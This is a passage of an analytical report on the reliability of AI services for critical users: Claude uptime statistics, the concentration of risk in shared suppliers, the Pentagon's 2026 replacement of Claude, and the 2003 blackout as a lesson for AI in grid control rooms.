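| Service | 90 days to 10 June | 90 days to 26 August | Hours lost in each period |
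|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website | 98.82% | 99.36% | 25, then 14 |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 18, then 12 |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% | 21, then 13 |
| Claude for Government | 99.92% | 100.0% | 2, then 0 |

At the summer rate, the API would be unavailable for about 47 hours a year. This is close to the 0.5% assumed in the examples of shared suppliers and far below Wu's figure of about 5%, which adds up the downtime of several products. Incident counts are even less informative. IsDown's *Claude Outage History* lists 183 incidents since October 2025, including a 21-hour fault in the pages where customers check their usage.

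Telephone engineers have traditionally aimed for "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. American electricity customers typically lose power for about two hours a year outside major storms. An AI service that is down for 47 hours looks poor by these standards, but the comparison is slightly unfair because people use electricity and telephone calls directly.

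The control-room software that grid operators already use is a better comparison. The 42 failures that NERC listed for 2024, at the recent average of 77 minutes each, add up to about 54 hours across all the control rooms in North America. A single Claude API customer would lose nearly that many hours in a year. NERC's figure leaves out failures too small to report, and Anthropic's includes hours when only some requests failed, so the true gap is narrower, though still very large. A utility that replaced its current monitoring software with a rented model would have to plan for routine outages.

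The government version of Claude had no recorded downtime in the summer period, a much better record than the other versions. It may have fewer users, have more spare capacity or be updated more slowly. Anthropic's figures don't show which, but they suggest that much of the downtime comes from how a supplier runs a service, and that customers with critical uses could ask for a more reliable one.

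Uptime percentages also don't show when outages happen. Claude's errors on 3 September lasted just under three hours. Even if every request had failed, that would have lowered a 90-day figure by only 0.13 percentage points, for example from 99.46% to 99.33%. The figure would be the same if the errors had come in short periods at night, while every other supplier was working. For a company with a backup supplier, the useful number is how long both suppliers are down at the same time, which no supplier's status page can show.

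### What a second supplier is worth

Dai advised companies to use several models, prepare other ways of working and plan for the loss of AI as they would for other interruptions. The events of 3 September support this advice but also show how a company could follow it and gain very little. Suppose a firm used Claude to diagnose faults and had Grok, a different company's model, as its backup. If the Memphis outage did affect Claude, both would have failed that morning because they relied on the same group of buildings. Gemini would have been a better backup that day, but the firm would have needed to notice that Google was due to start renting SpaceX capacity a month later.

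Customers can seldom find this out for themselves. Dai told ITPro that without a clear explanation from suppliers, companies cannot judge how concentrated their risks are or how likely an outage is to recur. Financial regulators have similar concerns. A customer can at least ask each supplier where it processes requests, how much of its capacity comes from other companies, and what it would switch off first if it lost a data centre.

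A backup that nobody has used is also hard to count on. The company has to give the second model the same data and permissions, adapt its instructions and check that it finds the same faults. The company also needs a request limit high enough for a full day's work, because a supplier that is absorbing other suppliers' customers may turn away those who haven't reserved capacity. Switching the real work over for a quiet day each month would test most of this, but not the surge in demand that occurs only when many other companies are switching too.

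The Memphis contracts carry a further risk because either SpaceX or Anthropic can end them on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that SpaceX could use the clause to take back the machines if Grok needed them. Cape Fear Advisors counted two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, in *Anthropic, Amended*, its November 2026 commentary on Anthropic's listing documents. Either company can give notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other, so Anthropic could lose the capacity by the end of May.

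At that price, the SpaceX agreements would cost about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects about $45.8 billion of longer-term capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others in the year to September 2027. Short-term capacity costs more, so the SpaceX machines make up a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than of its spending, but replacing them within 90 days would still be difficult. SpaceX has a strong reason not to give notice, since it would lose the rent. If it did give notice, Claude would probably become slower, scarcer or more expensive before it became unavailable. A hospital or water company that relied on Claude would be affected, but the 90 days' notice would go to Anthropic.

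## Government and the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The US Defense Department gave itself six months in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and took a little over seven. It could keep using Claude in the meantime, and several rival suppliers wanted the work. The case therefore gives a fair idea of how long a large organisation needs to replace one AI model with another in good conditions. The department withdrew from a working service, since Claude never broke down and Anthropic's other customers kept using it.

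### The dispute and the deadline

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. They aimed to bring Claude into systems certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude became the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, and a $200 million defence contract followed in July 2025.

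*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argued that a supplier that restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command and puts troops at risk. Anthropic feared that Claude could be misused for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so it wanted to rule out both. It argued that such narrow limits would not interfere with operational decisions.

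On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Federal rules define a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the government usually reserves the label for foreign suppliers. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal notice in early March was narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

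The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the military kept using Claude in that war even though the Pentagon had just called Claude a danger to national security. Dependence had made a quick shutdown difficult, as Sienicki and Sienicki warned it could.

### What the department had to replace

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that replacing one model with another is simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap takes minutes. People spent the rest of the seven months dealing with what they had built around Claude and what they had learned about it.

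Much of this was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Reuters reported in a March article carried by Air Force Times that Maven relied on prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks), many of which developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. Prompts that work well with one model can give worse results with another, so engineers have to test them again.

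Maven therefore depended on Claude in two ways. Claude analysed information inside the product, and it had also helped developers write the product's code. The second kind of dependence comes with redesign and is easy to miss, because a list of the models running in a system would not include a tool that helped write its code.

Staff had also built their own agents to search large amounts of data, and they expected to lose those agents. Any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

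Staff also had to change their habits. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Staff who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed a second look. She worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. This risk is greatest just after a change of model, and staff would face it every time they switched to a fallback model they seldom used.

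But the department had not given Claude control of its equipment. Kahn said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Removing it slowed people's reading, analysis and programming, but ships and radios would have worked as before. Removal would be harder for a utility whose AI system operates switches or valves.

### The first weeks

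Reuters found that some staff had gone back to manual work within weeks. One official said people were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs that Claude used to do, including searching large datasets. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, although a senior official added that they should not have relied on a single tool.

Staff could fall back on Excel because they still had the data and knew how to search it. Few would have lost that skill after only a year or two of using Claude. The work took longer in Excel, but nobody told Reuters how much longer. Saunders called the expense of replacing the models substantial and also mentioned lost productivity, but gave no figures for either.

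Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to hold back, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet for one office, since a settlement would have made the rebuilding unnecessary. But each new workflow added to what staff would eventually have to move, and the delay left them less time to move it.

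Most of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and many preferred Claude and disliked the order, so they may have stressed the difficulties. Contractors' experiences differed. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single AI supplier for any part of its work. The department ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which some may never have done before.

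### Civilian agencies had days

Trump ordered most civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the military had already built Claude into its platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services told their employees to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). FedScoop found that NASA, the government's personnel office and the International Trade Administration had also stopped or planned to.

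A fast replacement can leave an agency with a less up-to-date model, as happened with StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot. Defense One (2026) reported that the department moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. On its own, it would have no information about the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, a serious gap in a foreign ministry, although staff could supply newer documents. Employees who had built custom tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after Trump's order, to move them.

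The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December 2025. It switched the service off but kept users' histories, according to FedScoop. Keeping them was sensible because old conversations can contain instructions and half-finished work that staff would otherwise have to recreate.

None of these reports describes a public service stopping. The agencies used Claude for jobs such as writing code and automating office work, most of which could wait or move to another chatbot. The civilian removals were the closest this case came to a sudden loss, but the agencies had adopted the affected tools only recently.

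### How the removal ended

The military's removal went more slowly and unevenly. The Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On 31 August, just after the six months ran out, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) described the addition as long-awaited.

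On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the remaining tenth could include some of the hardest to move. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and about five weeks after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

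Seven months is much shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certification. One likely reason is that his estimate was for replacing a whole system, while much of the work may have involved putting a new model into a system that was already approved. The department also had strong political reasons to hurry. But it said only that it had stopped using Claude, not that it had replaced everything Claude did, so some of the workflows and agents may have been dropped without a replacement.

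Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". According to Genbeta, the BBC's sources said that the military used Claude until late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Genbeta also reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline. The BBC's sources were former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, and some may have had old information. Michael was better placed to know, but he was defending a policy he had helped carry out. Both accounts could be partly right if the main Maven work moved early and some users or older workflows stayed on Claude. The Marine Corps' separate decision makes this plausible. Without a record of which model Maven used on which date, the safest conclusion is that the last uses of Claude ended between mid-September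 and early October.

### What the court rulings changed

Anthropic sued in March, and the two main rulings reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She had already temporarily blocked the supply-chain label and Trump's order to all agencies, and her final ruling barred the government from enforcing them. The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

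The ruling therefore did little to slow the military's removal of Claude. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Civilian agencies could legally use Claude again, but no ruling required them to, and the State Department had replaced it within days of the original order.

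On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, in a separate case about a second law the Pentagon had used. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Lin had found no clear basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether a supplier's limits on use make its product unreliable. A customer could reasonably treat such limits as a small withdrawal known in advance, because the model will not do certain jobs. If the contract states them clearly, they are much easier to plan for than a sudden shutdown.

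In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the decision threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision ...*). Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would have no duty to bring Claude back, and reinstating it would mean repeating much of the testing and certification. Staff who had waited for a settlement still had the work to do, even though Anthropic had won its first case.

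### One model or several

Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying "on one model". He worried mainly that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with second-rate tools. Using several models also makes it easier to replace any one of them. In early 2026 the department had no model other than Claude in established use on its classified networks, so it had to test and certify replacements after the dispute began.

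Some risk would have remained even with a second supplier. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order, but it later amended its agreements and said it had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons. If several suppliers want limits that the customer rejects, one change in the customer's policy could put all of them in dispute at once. This would be a common-mode failure caused by contract terms, and hosting the models in separate data centres would not prevent it.

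Michael also said that the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. This may be true, but in March Reuters' sources had widely regarded Claude as the best, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. AI models improved considerably in the six months between the two sets of opinions, so users comparing a new ChatGPT with the version of Claude they had used before the dispute would probably have preferred the newer model whichever company made it. A fair test would give the current models the same tasks, and Michael described no such test.

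One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference largely on GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude would have had the same restrictions on that portal. How an organisation connects a model to its work can matter more than which model it buys, and those connections are also the slowest part to replace.

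### What six months' notice was worth

The Pentagon's experience is a poor guide to a sudden loss, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency has 100 workflows built on one model, and its engineers can rebuild, test and certify four a week on another, so the whole job takes 25 weeks. With enough notice, each workflow runs on the old model until its replacement is ready and is out of use for only a day. Without notice, all 100 stop at once and return four a week. In the table, a workflow-week is one workflow out of use for one week.

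| Working notice | Average time out of use | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1 day | 14 workflow-weeks |
| 13 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 320 workflow-weeks |
| None | 13 weeks | 1,300 workflow-weeks |

Halving the notice multiplies the loss by more than twenty, because 48 workflows are still unfinished when the old model stops. An agency that has 26 weeks but spends the first 13 hoping for a settlement would have the loss shown in the second row. If Anthropic lost the capacity it gets from SpaceX and its customers had to change models, the 90 days' notice in those contracts would leave them in much the same position.

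A real agency could reduce these losses by rebuilding its most important workflows first, doing some of the work by hand, or relaxing certification in an emergency. Relaxing certification is risky because hurried engineers might approve a model whose mistakes they have not learned to recognise. The calculation also assumes that a suitable replacement exists. The Pentagon could choose among three large suppliers in 2026, but an ordered shutdown might leave no such choice.

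## Electricity, from the 2003 blackout to AI in today's utilities

The best-documented case of a grid losing its monitoring without warning is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the US cost. The software that failed beforehand contained no AI, but it was meant to show operators what had gone wrong, and utilities are now starting to use AI for parts of that job.

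### 14 August 2003 by the clock

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, on lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy. Its operators relied on an energy management system that sounded an alarm whenever a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), also monitored the area. MISO used a state estimator, a program that turns measurements from across the grid into one consistent model. Another program used that model to calculate what would happen if a particular line or power station failed.

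MISO's model went wrong at about 12:15 because it showed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst turned off the automatic runs while fixing the problem, then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed and the model still showed it as working, so the program still could not produce a solution. It was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

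FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled just after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind the stalled program, and at 14:41 the server running it failed. The system moved everything to a backup server, as designed, including the stalled program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

| Time | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt (MW) generating unit on Lake Erie shut down | FirstEnergy, which did not check what a further loss would do |
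| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stopped | Apparently nobody |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed | Computer staff, who did not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and disconnected | Nobody at FirstEnergy or MISO |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree and disconnected | A tree-trimming crew, which reported the wrong line |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touched a tree and disconnected for good | AEP, a neighbouring utility, which called at 15:45 |
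| 16:05 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected | PJM, the coordinator next door, had warned of the overload at 15:56 |

None of the three lines that hit trees was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of that limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland then overheated, sagged and disconnected too, until the Sammis–Star line was carrying more than 120% of its rating. Its protective relays treated the high current and low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected the line. Five minutes later the north-eastern grid was breaking into separate islands.

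### Ninety minutes without alarms

For most of that afternoon, the rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. If the operators had known that their alarms had failed, they could have gone through the screens by hand. This would have been slow, but the task force thought operators could potentially keep control of a grid that way. Since they didn't know, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

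FirstEnergy's operators then took the lack of alarms as a reason to reject correct information from outside. AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy replied that it had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. A minute later, FirstEnergy's mistaken answers led AEP to dismiss its own correct readings as a "fluke", even though an AEP technician had confirmed the event.

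Other parts of the system also seemed to be working when they weren't. After both servers failed, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every program appeared to be running, and concluded they had fixed it. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. Bainbridge seems to have had similar failures in mind when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

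An operator told the computer staff at 15:42 that nothing seemed to be updating. That was 88 minutes after the alarms stopped and 24 minutes before Sammis–Star disconnected. If the software had triggered a warning when it failed at 14:14, the operators would have had 51 minutes before the first of the three large lines failed, and 112 minutes before the cascade.

The delay also increased the amount of power that operators would have had to cut to contain the failure. The task force estimated through modelling that deliberately cutting 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Shortly before that line disconnected, the necessary cut was 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand. The blackout interrupted 61,800 MW, roughly 41 times as much.

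The operators learned of the fault too late to repair it safely. The only fix was to restart the whole energy management system, which would have left them with even less information until the restart finished. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious. A control room that loses an AI tool during an emergency could face the same choice.

Telling the operators that the alarms had failed might not have been enough. FirstEnergy had given them no simulator training for emergencies, and it did not routinely study what the next failure would do. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. That is a fair assignment of responsibility, because the software was old, had failed before and was due for replacement. But the hidden fault explains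 why the operators did nothing for so long. NERC's later records show that operators elsewhere have since lost entire control systems without customers losing power. One likely reason is that operators readily notice a blank screen.

### What AI does for utilities in 2026

Utilities use AI mostly for planning and maintenance, and an employee acts on its results. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting demand, forecasting weather and deciding where to cut back trees among the established uses. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of trees near its lines. Such inspection could have helped in Ohio, where FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year and still missed how close the trees had grown.

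Forecasts are among the easier AI tools for a grid operator to lose. Britain's national control room has used solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose machine-learning model uses satellite images to predict how clouds will change solar output over the next few hours. Without these forecasts, the operator could return to older methods and keep more power stations ready in case those methods were wrong. This would cost money, but customers would probably not notice.

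Losing a maintenance model could be harder. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI helps utilities decide which equipment to service first, but that uneven results and poor records limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. If such a utility lost its model, its staff would have trouble continuing the work by hand. They would have the last list of priorities but not the reasons for its order, so they could not update it as equipment aged.

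Some of this AI comes from outside suppliers. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on forecasting. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, told Utility Dive that executives who had doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in projects alongside drones and cloud computing.

AI is also starting to advise operators in control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation in 2022. By mid-2024 it had produced a guide for operators that discusses using AI to cope with too much data and too many demands on their attention.

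Progress has been slower than these descriptions suggest. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, concluded from its own trials that AI's potential is enormous but will take time to realise (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a US government programme to apply AI to science and energy, now funds tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

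Grids have plenty of automatic control, but almost none of it uses AI. Relays disconnect faulty lines, and a program called automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand. FirstEnergy lost that program for about 27 minutes in 2003, with no apparent effect on the blackout. AI comes closest to direct control where companies use it to manage large groups of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats.

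Losing that kind of AI could affect the grid immediately. Suppose one model manages 50,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kW. If they are all discharging when the model disappears, and all stop, the grid loses 250 MW at once. If they all start charging instead, the change is 500 MW, nearly as much as the loss of the Lake Erie unit. The manufacturer can prevent this by having each battery continue its last schedule and then change over at a random time. This is the static stability that Amazon's engineers aim for.

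### Connection studies in Texas

Before a large new customer connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether its demand would overload lines or disturb voltages, including after other equipment has failed. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 large projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025. About 70% of the large projects seeking a connection are data centres, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. The large projects together are forecast to need more than 250,000 MW, roughly three times the highest demand Texas had recorded by 2025. Many will probably never open, but ERCOT still has to study them, and the results for one project can become outdated as soon as others join the queue.

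In an invented example, engineers test 200 possible equipment failures for each of the 225 requests, which takes 45,000 simulations. They may have to repeat many of these whenever the list of projects changes. A machine-learning model trained on earlier simulations can estimate the results much faster. If it can safely rule out nine in ten cases, the engineers have 4,500 left to simulate in full.

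*Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are working together on machine learning for this kind of planning. The Genesis Mission also funds tools to speed up connection studies. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT's separate research programme includes machine-learning models for optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line.

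If such a model disappeared, the power would stay on, but engineers would go back to full simulations and the queue would lengthen. A model that wrongly rules out a dangerous case is more worrying, because the utility might build lines and substations based on the mistake and keep them for decades. Running full simulations on a random sample of the cases it ruled out would catch some of these errors and keep the engineers in practice.

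### New York's audit of utilities' AI

Regulators can plan for the loss of AI only if they know where utilities use it. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, ordered electricity, gas and water companies to report where they use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes regulators' concern that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

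Each company had 60 days, until about 16 November, to submit a complete inventory of its uses of AI and disclose its policies and procedures for them. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Companies must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country.

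The commission defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. An ordinary demand forecast could qualify, so the inventories may be long and could list easily replaced forecasts beside tools that staff can no longer do without.

The order's reasons include invented answers, bias, privacy, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system that works in familiar conditions fails in unfamiliar ones. Most of these are faults in a model that is still running. Rory Christian, the commission's chairman, said some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Dennis DiBari, of the state department that supports the commission, called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that did not exist a few years ago.

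The inventories would be most useful for planning if they also listed the company that hosts each model and how long the utility could work without the model. The commission could then see which utilities shared a host. A list of hosts would also interest attackers, so the commission would have good reason to keep it confidential.

### NERC and the loss of control-room tools

NERC has been fairly positive about AI. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for an Energy Department inquiry that followed an October 2023 presidential order, concentrated on how AI could support reliability while the grid changes quickly. NERC's rules on losing control-room software apply whether or not the software uses AI, and several address what went wrong in Ohio.

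Under NERC's current standards, a transmission operator must have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software fails. It must assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes, and must be able to restore the main functions of a lost control centre from a backup within two hours. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003, and MISO's automatic analysis was effectively out of service for nearly four hours.

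These duties would apply to an AI system that took over the alarms or the assessments, but they may not apply to an AI adviser that is officially optional, even if operators have come to depend on it. Operators could then meet every requirement and still be badly slowed down by losing it.

A backup control centre is also little help against the loss of a remote AI model if both centres use the same model. The simplest protection is a method that needs no AI, such as the grid companies' "Spare Tire" procedures.

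### Restarting a grid from nothing

Restarting a grid after a total blackout, known as a black start, is the hardest task in running it. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with diesel engines or batteries.

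The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Operators open switches to divide the dead network into sections, so that the first generator does not have to supply everything at once.
2. They start a black-start unit and use it to energise a line to a larger power station.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because the generator needs a steady load and a large jump in demand could stop it.
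4. They start more stations and gradually enlarge the island of working grid.
5. They join neighbouring islands once the voltage, frequency and timing of the two match.

A common rule of thumb limits the demand from each added block of customers to about 5% of the generating capacity already running. With 200 MW running, operators can add about 10 MW at a time. Heaters and refrigerators all starting together can temporarily double a district's usual demand. If demand would double, the next block has to be a district that normally uses only 5 MW.

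If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can draw power from it. Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Operators brought in electricity from France and Morocco while hydroelectric stations restarted parts of the network from within. Portugal had its transmission grid back shortly after midnight, and Spain at about four in the morning.

AI could plausibly help with a restart, for example by choosing the order of switching or predicting how much demand will return in each district. There is no well-documented case of an operator using a remotely hosted AI model in a real black start. American operators work from written restoration plans, practise them in drills, and test each black-start unit at least every three years. If drills start to include an AI planner, staff could get used to it and let the written plan go out of date without anyone deciding to abandon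 it.

### Data centres that need the grid

If grid operators came to rely on a remote AI model during a restart, the grid would depend on data centres that themselves need the grid for electricity. Emergency generators would only delay the problem. Suppose the data centre has diesel for 48 hours, the control room has diesel for 72, and the telephone equipment between them has batteries for 8. The operators would lose the AI after 8 hours, even though all the model's computers were still running. Spain's restart took almost twice that long. The AI is available only until the shortest reserve in the chain runs out, and that reserve may belong to a company that doesn't know the grid depends on it. Telecommunications companies have already had outages in which their own engineers lost access to the network.

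Under the 5% rule, a data centre that uses 300 MW cannot be reconnected until about 6,000 MW of generation is running, unless it can switch on its equipment in stages. It would be among the last customers to return, although the operators might want its AI at the beginning. They could avoid the problem by running a smaller model on computers in the control centre, or by reaching a model in a distant region over a satellite link that has its own power. The local model is probably the better choice because it depends on fewer companies.

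Data centres can also disturb a grid that is working normally. When the voltage dips, their power supplies switch to batteries and generators, which protects the computers and keeps AI services available but removes a large amount of demand from the grid within seconds. This can make a small fault worse for everyone else on the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW in this way. Generators were then producing too much power, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

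American regulators worked on this problem for much of 2026. NERC issued its highest level of alert and required action on sudden losses of data-centre demand (Utility Dive, *Reliability*). In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals, which Patel (2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*) links to concerns about the grid's stability when large loads transfer.

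These measures treat a data centre as a customer whose behaviour can disrupt the grid. If grid operators come to need the AI inside it, they will also have to include it in the restoration plan, with a place in the order of reconnection and a tested communications link.

### Whether AI prevents more failures than it adds

The case for AI in the grid is strong, even though nobody has published a full comparison. Tree contacts, worn equipment and overloads cause outages every week, while the sudden loss of a utility's AI has not yet caused a recorded blackout. AI might also have helped in 2003. Between them, AEP, MISO, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's field staff had most of the clues, but nobody put them together in time. MISO received signals that switches had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to. A model given all of this information could have identified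 the lines that were out of service within minutes.

MISO's model failed in 2003 because it had the wrong status for two lines. An AI system using the same records could have started from the same mistake. It might also have presented a wrong answer as reliable, whereas the older program reported that it could not reach a solution.

The best figures on how much faster diagnosis and repair can help come from a form of automation older than modern AI. A 2014 US Energy Department review studied switches that locate a fault and automatically reroute power around it. They reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45%, and the total minutes of lost supply by up to 51%.

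Short AI outages would hardly reduce a benefit of that kind. Suppose a utility's AI prevents 100 faults a year when it is always available, but is down for 47 hours a year, as the Claude API would be at its summer 2026 rate of downtime. If faults are spread evenly, the AI would miss about half a fault a year. Even if the downtime came during a storm and the AI missed ten faults, it would still prevent 90.

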